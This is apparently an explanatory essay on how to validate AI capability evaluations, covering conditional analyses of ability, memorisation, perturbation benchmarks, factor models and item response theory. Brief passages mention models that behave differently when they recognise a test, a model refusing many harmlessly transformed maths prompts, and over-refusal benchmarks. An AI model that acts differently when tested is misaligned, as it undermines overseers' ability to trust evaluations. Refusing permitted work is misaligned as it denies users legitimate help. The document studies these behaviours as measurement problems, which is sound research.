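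A model may also fail because it doesn't attempt the task. For example, developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models much less likely to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that the models largely keep the ability to produce it, because a little further training can undo the effect and suitable prompts can get around it. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't do what the prompt asked. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently than in ordinary use, which can make their scores too high or too low.

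Whether the test conditions excuse a failure depends on the claim. If an auction house will only hold viewings by candlelight, Kevin's results by candlelight are the ones that matter to it.

### Fair conditions for two models

Suppose a second expert, Elyna, can detect Ming forgeries only while humming show tunes. A tester who insists on silence treats Kevin and Elyna identically but handicaps only Elyna. The same prompt can likewise suit one model and handicap another. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each does best, out of those that could occur in the intended use.

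HELM, a Stanford framework for testing many language models on many tasks, gave every model the same prompts. Percy Liang and his colleagues, who developed HELM, knew that tailored prompts would produce better results, but they regarded prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin object that this turns a claim about the model into a claim about its users. It seems useful to compare models both on the same prompt and on the best prompt for each. A firm whose 500 employees will all use one standard prompt should test every model with that prompt, while a regulator who wants to know which model is potentially more dangerous should look for each model's best prompt.

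But looking for the best prompt can inflate the score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 67% with each of ten prompts, and the evaluator tries each on 120 questions. If the ten results are independent, the best will be about 73% on average, purely by luck. The evaluator should choose the prompt using one set of questions and report the score on another.

### The same problems, presented differently

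*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes how mathematical problems look without changing their numbers, logic or answers. It applies 13 transformations to the problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. One transformation reverses the letters of every word, another alternates the problem's words with those of a second problem, and a third writes the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt always explains how to recover the original, which a person could do with pen and paper.

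The five open-weight models often failed. For the worst affected, accuracy fell by 54% on average across the transformations, and some transformations caused a drop of up to 100%. Of the three commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the transformed prompts. A refusal earns the same score as a wrong answer, but it is hardly evidence that Claude couldn't solve the problem.

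A model that failed a transformed problem may have failed at decoding the text rather than at the mathematics. It could also have run out of tokens while decoding, because each answer was limited to 32,000 tokens and an unfinished answer counted as a failure. An evaluator who saw only the transformed problems could therefore have concluded that some of these models were unable to do mathematics that they normally do well.

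To remove the decoding, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt, raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, and scored only the last problem. All the open models became less accurate on the last problem as the number of problems before it increased. A failure at the end of a long session is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve the problem when it comes first.

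Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret. On the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, one model that Kelly and colleagues tested answered all four questions in a group correctly for only 18.6% of the groups, but at least one for more than 98%. The model may have the relevant abilities but use them erratically, or it may sometimes guess correctly when there are few possible answers. Repeating the questions that have many possible answers would help distinguish these explanations, because a lucky guess is much less likely on those questions.

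### Finding the step that failed

Many tasks have several steps, and a model that is good at the target ability can fail at an earlier step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, proposes giving the model results for the earlier steps and seeing how its performance changes. It calls the success rate without help natural capability, the success rate with correct results for the earlier steps intrinsic capability, and the success rate with false results resilience capability.

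Suppose a model has to add up the prices in a photograph of a receipt. It gets the total right 55% of the time without help and 95% of the time when the tester also types out the prices. Most of its failures must come from reading the receipt, so it would be wrong to report that it can't add. If the tester types out false prices and the model is still right 50% of the time, it is evidently checking them against the photograph.

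The method can locate a failure only in a step the tester has listed. If some receipts include a discount that the typed prices leave out, the model could still get the total wrong for a reason unrelated to addition.

### When a pass has another explanation

Kevin could get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries. He might remember these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear, if the forgeries happen to be the most worn. More vases from the same collection won't rule out the second explanation, because sorting by wear will work on those too. To test that explanation, the tester needs worn genuine vases and pristine forgeries.

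In 2019, Thomas McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on tests that ask whether a conclusion follows from a premise. BERT scored highly, but the researchers found that three simple rules about the form of the sentences could explain most of its success. One rule was to accept a conclusion if its words also appeared in the premise. This rule often works, but it would accept "The dealer fooled the forger" as following from "The dealer was fooled by the forger". When the researchers wrote examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

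The other example, which concerns memory, is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. This dataset contains paired measurements, such as altitude and temperature, and the task is to decide which one affects the other. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the dataset. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 took its answers from there, since it could also have learned from geography textbooks that temperature falls with altitude. But a high score on these pairs could no longer show that GPT-4 could work out causes for itself.

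Whether recall undermines a test result depends on the claim the result is used to support. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as reproducing training text almost exactly, where the model usually succeeds only if the wording barely changes. It warns against treating every correct recollection as memorisation in this sense. If a question tests whether a model knows the definition of a logical fallacy, a model that recalls the definition has that knowledge. Recall is a rival explanation only if someone cites the answer as evidence of reasoning.

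### Replacing the facts

One way to test for such explanations is to change the questions. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, researchers reported in 2024 that adding one irrelevant clause to GSM8K word problems reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested nine newer models by replacing familiar facts with invented ones. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of every passage with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the new versions coherent, so if a passage divided fourteen casualties into nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. An AI system drafted the material, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking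 it and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

Some answers should change when the facts change, and others should stay the same. On reasoning questions whose answers should change, all nine models did significantly worse with the invented facts. Some questions needed no reasoning because the passage stated the answer. For three of the models, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

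| Model | Reasoning, answer should change | Reasoning, answer should stay the same | Stated answer, should change | Stated answer, should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | −9.3 | −1.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | −7.0 | −2.2 |

Familiar facts evidently help these models. But their scores fell about as much when they only had to find an answer in the passage as when they had to reason, so the drop isn't good evidence of a weakness in reasoning. Scores fell very little when the stated answer was the same in both versions, which suggests that part of the difficulty is giving unfamiliar answers. The figures are uncertain by roughly three to six points either way, so small differences between the columns mean little.

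Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply recalling stored answers, which would lead them to answer questions about the invented passage with real-world facts. The models rarely did this, even when they answered wrongly. The results therefore support the modest conclusion that these models score several points higher on familiar material than on unfamiliar material. Eight of the nine models have openly available parameters and the ninth is Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gap may differ for the strongest models of late 2026.

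### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

The natural definition of ability, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions, is too broad. It correctly implies that Kevin can detect forgeries despite failing by candlelight, because he succeeds at noon. But it also implies that he can detect them if he has memorised the test vases.

Philosophers have long tried to define ability with a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a version in which someone has the ability to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried to. This definition is awkward to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether a model tries to do anything. Harding and Sharadin instead propose that a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across the queries, it reliably succeeds at X when the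 best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X. They call being directed at X in this sense "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

An explanation can be judged by how well it predicts what would happen if the situation were different. For example, Kevin will reject a worn but genuine vase if he is sorting by wear, but accept it if he is detecting forgeries.

The behavioural test proposed for language models has two conditions. The output must change when the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to X, and it must stay the same when the change is irrelevant to X. A relevant change usually alters the query, and an irrelevant one alters only how the prompt phrases it. The tester should use only changes that could occur in the setting the claim is about.

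If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, the tester can change 23 to 24. A model that is adding should then give a different answer. The tester can also ask "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and the answer should still be 57. A model can pass both checks even if its original answer is wrong. If it consistently answers 56, and gives 57 when the 23 becomes 24, it seems to be attempting addition and getting it wrong.

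Now suppose the prompt says "Whatever I ask, output 57" before asking for 23 + 34. The model again answers 57, but it will also answer 57 if the question becomes 24 + 34, so it fails the first condition. The better explanation is that it is repeating the number it was told to output. The tester can check this by replacing the 57 in the instruction with another number and seeing whether the model outputs that number instead.

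In another prompt, the tester asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to answer 57. If the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", the answer will probably change, and the model will then fail the second condition. If each of the 11 whole numbers from 50 to 60 is equally likely, the chance that the model answers 57 again is 1 in 11, and the chance that it does so for all of three rewordings is 1 in 1,331.

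An ordinary test with many sums would also expose the first trick, because 57 is the right answer for only 38 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The behavioural test is more useful when another explanation predicts right answers throughout an ordinary test, as wear did for Kevin's vases and word overlap did for many of BERT's questions.

### The protocol, step by step

Harding and Sharadin build the behavioural test into a procedure for deciding whether a model can do X:

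1. Choose an operationalisation construct and generate many queries from it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompt templates, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn every query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Apply a test, chosen in advance, of whether each output is directed at X, and discard the outputs that fail.
5. Look at how often the remaining outputs are successful. If they are reliably successful under at least one set of conditions, the model can do X. If there is no such set, it can't.

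Here is an invented run with 200 queries and one set of conditions. The model is right 150 times, so its ordinary score is 75%. The behavioural test then discards 80 outputs:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 70 | 10 | 80 | 87.5% |
| Kept | 80 | 40 | 120 | 66.7% |
| All outputs | 150 | 50 | 200 | 75% |

The discarded outputs were correct more often than the others, as would be expected if the model had memorised many of those answers. Without them, the model's score falls from 75% to 67%. If the claim requires 70%, the new score is too low. However, only 120 outputs remain, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 75%.

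The evaluator would then repeat the run under other conditions. If the model gets 171 of 190 kept outputs right with a different prompt, it scores 90% and passes under the protocol despite the earlier 67%. As with any search for the best prompt, the evaluator should confirm the result on new queries.

### Problems with discarding outputs

Discarding outputs can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model is right on 100 of 200 queries, and the behavioural test discards 90 outputs, of which only 10 are right. That leaves 90 right answers out of 110, so the score rises from 50% to 82%. This could happen if the model attempts the easy queries and produces irrelevant text on the hard ones.

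Harding and Sharadin anticipate this problem. They say the evidence becomes more reliable as the model attempts more queries, and that evaluators should be wary of ability claims when the model attempts only a narrow range of queries. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of discarded outputs with the score. In the example, readers could then see that the 82% covers just over half of the queries, and ask whether the rest were harder.

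The behavioural test can also remove random mistakes. Suppose a model actually adds but makes a random slip one time in ten. The tester asks each question twice, in different words, and discards the first answer if the second one differs. Out of 100 first answers, 90 are right, and about 81 of these are kept because the second answer is right too. The other 10 are wrong, and hardly any of them are kept, because the model is unlikely to make the same slip twice. So the score on the remaining answers is close to 100%, although the model's true accuracy is 90%.

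The evaluator can avoid this by asking each question many times and looking at the whole pattern of answers. If a model answers 57 to nine wordings and 67 to the tenth, addition is still the best explanation of its answers, and the 67 should count as an error. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes an alternative that discards no results. It treats each result as the sum of the model's ability, a shift caused by the wording, and random noise, and estimates the ability by averaging over natural rewordings. This keeps the slips, but also counts failures caused by bad prompts, which Harding and Sharadin would attribute to the background conditions.

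### When there is nothing irrelevant to change

For some abilities, every change to the input is relevant. In translation, rewording the source sentence may well require a different translation, so the tester can't expect the same output. Even where rewording shouldn't change the correct answer, it may be unclear how much rewording is enough. A model that has memorised the answer to a famous puzzle may still give the memorised answer after someone has changed a few words.

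Behaviour also can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every possible situation. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding language and sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. If both would always lead to the same answers, changing the input can't separate them.

Harding and Sharadin accept these limits. They offer the behavioural test as one way to apply their definition, and say that in some cases researchers may have to look inside the model. They also think that an unusual method can amount to an ability if it always works. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. That seems right for many practical purposes, since an auction house has no reason to care how he does it if he can't get it wrong.

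An older objection is that someone may be unable to try. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Similarly, perfect safety training might produce a model that never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt. That model might still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

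Harding and Sharadin reply that they could also require the model to have some practically available action that would lead to success if attempted. An action is more available the more likely the model is to produce it, and no such action would be available to the perfectly trained model. In practice, an evaluator can never try every prompt. If a small amount of further training brings the hate speech back, Harding and Sharadin would treat that as indirect evidence that the original model could produce it.

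### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define capabilities without any notion of trying. They regard a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. To measure fragility, an engineer keeps the glass the same, varies the force, and records when it breaks. To measure a capability, an evaluator should keep the model the same, vary how demanding the task is, and record how the chance of success changes. They write this chance as

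$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where *v* is the behaviour, such as giving the right answer, *π* stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and *θ* for the relevant properties of the model.

For arithmetic, these features might be the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The evaluator has to choose and measure them before testing the model. Suppose one model gets 99% of two-digit sums right, 95% of four-digit sums, 60% of eight-digit sums and 10% of sixteen-digit sums, while another gets 66% right at every length. Both would score 66% on a test with equal numbers of each length. But the first model is reliable on short sums, while the second is unreliable at every length and must be failing for some reason other than length.

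Voudouris and colleagues compare averaging benchmark scores to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight improvised indicators into it, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand. If five of the eight react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". This number tends to rise with the real temperature, but it depends on which indicators were available and has no meaning for a different set.

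Their account deals with refusals by separating capabilities from propensities. A capability depends on how demanding the task is, and a propensity depends on incentives, such as whether the user has given a good reason for the request. A model that refuses to write malware for a stranger but writes it for someone who claims to be a security researcher shows a difference in propensity. Harding and Sharadin would reach a similar conclusion by discarding the refusals.

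The main difficulty, which Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has a mature theory of what makes tasks hard for AI models. Their approach also doesn't rule out memorised answers. If a model had memorised the test sums of every length from its training data, its success rate would be high at every length, and the evaluator might conclude that it could add numbers of any length. Evaluators still need new questions, or a measure of how familiar each question is to the model.

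Harding and Sharadin's protocol is better suited to deciding whether a set of right answers is evidence of an ability at all. Once that is settled, measuring how success varies with difficulty is more informative, because it shows how difficult a task the model can handle. Evaluators could also use this method for tasks that are too dangerous to test, by varying the difficulty of harmless tasks and extrapolating to the dangerous ones, provided that the same features make both kinds hard.

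### Evidence from inside a model

Voudouris and colleagues argue that evaluators can measure a capability without knowing how the model works, just as engineers can find the force that breaks a glass without studying its molecules. This is true if the claim is only about what the model will do. But two models that give the same answers may work differently, and the difference could matter for questions nobody has asked yet. For example, a model that looked up the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers in a table would give the same answers as one that calculated them, until someone asked it to add three-digit numbers.

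Internal evidence can also help to explain failures. In the experiment with several problems in one prompt, Golikov and colleagues examined the models' attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. They measured how it was split between the current problem, the general instructions and the earlier problems, and concluded that the earlier reasoning was interfering with the current problem. This supports the view that the models failed because of the test conditions. Attention shares alone don't show what caused the errors, but the experiment also showed that accuracy fell when the researchers added earlier problems.

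The simplest way to look for information inside a model is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the model's internal activity. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, warns that a successful probe shows only that the information is recoverable, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might recover both numbers in a sum from a model that is reciting a memorised answer.

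Changing the internal activity provides stronger evidence. Suppose researchers find the part of a model's activity that seems to represent 23 in "23 + 34", and alter it to represent 24. If the answer changes from 57 to 58, the model is probably using that representation to add. This applies the behavioural test inside the model, and it can work even when there is no suitable way to change the prompt.

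Researchers have found evidence of this kind in Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. It represents the state of the board and uses that representation to predict legal moves. Some commentators have concluded that language models build models of the world and, to some extent, understand it. Wu accepts that such a representation can support real reasoning, including about untested situations, but argues that using a representation and acquiring a new one are different abilities.

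Wu gives the example of two systems that have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they answer every question about the map identically. Both then receive complete reports about the connections between the places in a different environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference, and neither could looking inside the systems to confirm that they were using that map. A tester has to give a system a new environment to find out whether it can learn a new map.

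## Comparing a test with other tests and with a theory of the ability

Most evaluators can't look inside the models they test, but they can check whether a test agrees with other tests. If two tests both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, which means that a reasoning test agrees less closely with tests of other abilities, such as knowledge of history. If every test agreed equally well with every other, their agreement would not be evidence that any of them measured reasoning in particular.

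Researchers usually express the agreement as a correlation across many models. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and negative if models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

### Two abilities in two formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. With this table, a researcher can tell whether tests agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In the invented example below, many models take a multiple-choice test and an open task for each of two abilities. Each figure on the diagonal is a reliability, the correlation between two equivalent versions of the same test.

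| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, open task | Knowledge, open task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.80 | | |
| Reasoning, open task | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.80 | |
| Knowledge, open task | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Tests of the same ability in different formats correlate at only 0.35, while tests of different abilities in the same format correlate at 0.70, so these tests mostly measure how well models handle each format. A model's score on the open knowledge task therefore predicts its score on the open reasoning task better than its multiple-choice reasoning score does.

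The table would look like this if the ability accounted for 20% of the variation in each test's scores, skill with the format for 60% and chance for 20%, and if the two abilities correlated at 0.5 and skill with the two formats at 0.25. Tests of the same ability in different formats would then correlate at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35, and tests of different abilities in the same format at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.70. If the ability accounted for 60% and skill with the format for 20%, these correlations would be 0.65 and 0.50, which is much closer to what a test designer hopes for.

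An evaluator who used only multiple-choice tests could easily miss the problem. Two equivalent multiple-choice reasoning tests would correlate at 0.80, which looks like excellent agreement, but only a quarter of that correlation would come from reasoning.

### Correcting for noisy tests

Chance errors make two tests agree less than the abilities behind them do. If researchers know how reliable each test is, they can estimate what the correlation would be without these errors:

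$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.56 between tests with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 becomes 0.56/√0.56, or about 0.75. What looked like moderate agreement is then fairly strong.

The correction raises 0.35 to 0.44 and 0.70 to 0.88, so format still matters more than ability for the tests in the table. The correction removes only the effect of chance errors, and a format that suits some models better than others has the same effect every time. The correction can also give an impossible result if the reliabilities are too low. With reliabilities of 0.5 for both tests, the 0.56 would become 1.12, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

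The number of models also affects how precise a correlation is. If the correlation across 20 unrelated models is 0.56, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.80. Language models often belong to families that share a design and training data, so 20 models may provide less evidence than 20 separate people would.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to 56 benchmarks and ran them on 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen of the benchmarks concern capabilities, and 39 concern safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Benchmark designers describe what they measure in many ways, so the researchers grouped the benchmarks under shared labels such as "reasoning", "knowledge" and "bias". They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

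They first excluded eight benchmarks. Four of these ranked models partly by whether their answers had the form the scorer expected. The instructions for one, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

The other four hardly separated the best model from the middle one. Leaving them out makes sense, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. For the same reason, this method is of little use for testing abilities that every model has. If all 53 models can add two-digit numbers perfectly, their addition scores won't correlate with anything, even though the models can add.

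Among the remaining benchmarks, the reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with the knowledge benchmarks. Desai and colleagues checked this using the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted answers they had held back, first assigning each model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a right answer received a higher predicted probability of being right than a wrong one did. When one benchmark was for reasoning and the other for knowledge, using two abilities raised this chance by only 0.011 on average, less than the gain of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities therefore hardly improved the predictions.

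The method can detect when benchmarks measure different abilities. Models that did better on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and using two abilities rather than one improved the predictions by 0.062.

Benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed weakly or not at all. Some of them may be bad, or a word like "bias" may cover several things that needn't go together. Desai and colleagues found that one benchmark's scores for gender bias and racial bias agreed better than two benchmarks' scores for gender bias, which is the pattern in the invented table. The second explanation doesn't easily account for this, because if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct things, the two gender bias scores should agree better.

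They also looked at scoring format in benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared format (multiple choice, free text matched to a fixed answer, or free text graded by a language model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly (coefficient 0.275) as a shared label (0.138). When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, a shared label no longer helped predict agreement. But every benchmark graded by a language model in this comparison tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format, so it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the ability.

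### A bias test that measures reading

The clearest case of a mislabelled benchmark is BBQ, which is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a commercial model. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have misread the passage.

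BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (plausible range 0.07 to 0.23). Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, one of the researchers, told the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid that a prejudiced model will pass if it is capable enough to spot the trap in a question, and an unprejudiced model will fail if it misses the trap.

The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't come only from old models. But Desai and colleagues acknowledge that some models are better than others at nearly everything, which alone would make reasoning benchmarks agree with knowledge benchmarks. To find out whether the two abilities are distinct, researchers need to separate them from general strength.

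### Latent factor models

Psychologists do this with a latent factor model, which explains many test scores by a few hidden quantities called factors. For one test-taker, the basic model is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where *x* is the list of test scores, *f* is the list of factors, *e* contains errors specific to each test, and *L* is a table of loadings, which say how strongly each score depends on each factor. Suppose that two reasoning tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a reasoning factor. With scores on a standard scale, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a knowledge test has a loading of 0.8 on a knowledge factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, the first reasoning test should correlate with it at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Researchers work in the other direction, starting from the correlations and looking for the factors and loadings that best reproduce them.

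Ryan Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two earlier factor analyses of language models' test scores. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found a factor that affected every test and accounted for about 66% of the variation. They called it artificial general ability.

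Kearns suspected that such a general factor mostly reflects model size (the number of parameters). Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so size alone can make scores on unrelated tests correlate. The same happens in a primary school, where older children are better at both reading and arithmetic. Finding out whether the two skills are related for any other reason requires comparing children of the same age. Similarly, if two tests correlate at 0.70 with each other and each correlates at 0.60 with model size, their correlation among models of equal size is (0.70 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.53.

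His "structured capabilities" model keeps the equation above and adds a second one for the factors:

$$f = w \log n + u$$

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* measures how much each capability grows with size, and *u* is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also rescaled the scores, because accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, starting at the accuracy expected from guessing and flattening near 100%.

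He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he allowed for model size. With an ordinary factor model, he found one factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. With the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was most important for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for keeping track of several steps.

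Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but his own comparison doesn't quite support this. When he fitted the rescaled scores without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so rescaling alone was enough to remove the dominant factor. A link with size also wouldn't make a general ability unreal, just as a child's reading ability is real even though it improves with age.

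Including size improved the model's fit on measures that penalise complexity, but not on the others. Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task he had left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading rival method and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the average improvement came from one task.

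The sample of 4,395 is also less impressive than it looks. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, so we can't tell from the thesis whether the same factors would appear in another format. Its best-supported findings are that model size can account for part of the agreement between tests, and that the number of "abilities" found depends on technical choices such as the scale of the scores.

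### Factors behind individual questions

One benchmark can contain questions that depend on different abilities, so *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analyzes individual questions. It uses results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of a test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) sets out, the chance that a model gets a question right is

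$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \theta + d)}}$$

where *θ* lists the model's abilities, *a* says how much the question depends on each, and *d* says how easy it is. Suppose a bias question has a weight of 2 for reasoning and 0.5 for safety, with *d* = 0. A model that scores 1 for reasoning and −1 for safety will get it right 82% of the time. A model with the opposite scores will get it right only 18% of the time, although it is the safer of the two.

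Ai2 didn't tell the program what any benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main dimensions emerged each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, and it named them general reasoning and safety. Six of the 16 benchmarks correlated with these dimensions as follows:

| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
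| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful but not harmless requests | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety dimension is reversed, so a strongly negative number in the last column means a close connection with safety. BBQ has almost no connection with safety, which agrees with the result from Desai and colleagues. Models score higher on WMDP if they don't know things that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, so models with stronger general reasoning do worse on it. A developer could raise a model's WMDP score by making it less capable in general.

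A single safety score can combine questions that are not equally related to safety. In HarmBench, requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less closely related to safety than requests for help with crimes. Ai2 also correctly predicted, 79% of the time, whether a model would get a particular unseen question right, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark.

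But Ai2, not the program, named the first dimension "reasoning", after seeing which benchmarks belonged together. MMLU-Pro and GPQA both require a lot of knowledge, so "general ability" would fit just as well. Ai2 points out that the dimensions also depend on which benchmarks are included. A set with six tests of spatial skill might have produced a spatial dimension. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could show a different pattern.

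### Three accounts of what it means to measure reasoning

Suppose a benchmark agrees with other reasoning tests in several formats, agrees less with tests of knowledge, and doesn't just measure model size. Whether it measures reasoning still depends on what "measures" means. Freiesleben compares three influential answers from psychology.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A test measures reasoning if its scores behave as the network predicts for reasoning.

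Samuel Messick (from 1989) and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, rather than to the test itself. In their view, people establish validity by setting out the argument from the score to the conclusion and supporting each step. Their account also includes the consequences of using the test.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) argued that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

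The three accounts require different evidence for the claim "this benchmark measures reasoning":

| Account | What the claim means | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores are related to other scores as a theory of reasoning predicts | Models with high scores also do well on tests of working memory, while scores on emotional intelligence tests are unrelated | Scores agree with trivia tests as closely as with other reasoning tests |
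| Messick and Kane | A particular conclusion or decision based on the scores is justified | Support for each step, for example from the score to choosing a model that checks contracts | High scorers check contracts badly, or developers start training for the benchmark |
| Borsboom | Models differ in a real attribute, reasoning, and this causes their scores to differ | Changing a model's reasoning, and nothing else, changes its score | Memorised answers cause the differences |

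### The case for the network

Freiesleben argues that the network account suits research on language models best. He thinks Borsboom's standard is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study the inside of models have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Even if the standard can't be met, Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about models' capabilities altogether, since such talk helps people predict what models will do.

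He complains that Messick and Kane offer little help in deciding what reasoning is. They ask whether a conclusion follows from a score, but for a concept this abstract, someone first has to say what the conclusion means. Kane himself accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

A researcher who follows Freiesleben specifies the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels, from bottom to top: narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor. The researcher designs and checks a test for each narrow task, combines the results into a weighted reasoning score, and then compares the correlations with those the theory predicts. In psychology, this is slow because the same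 people have to take dozens of tests. A language model can take them all in a day or so, which makes much richer networks feasible.

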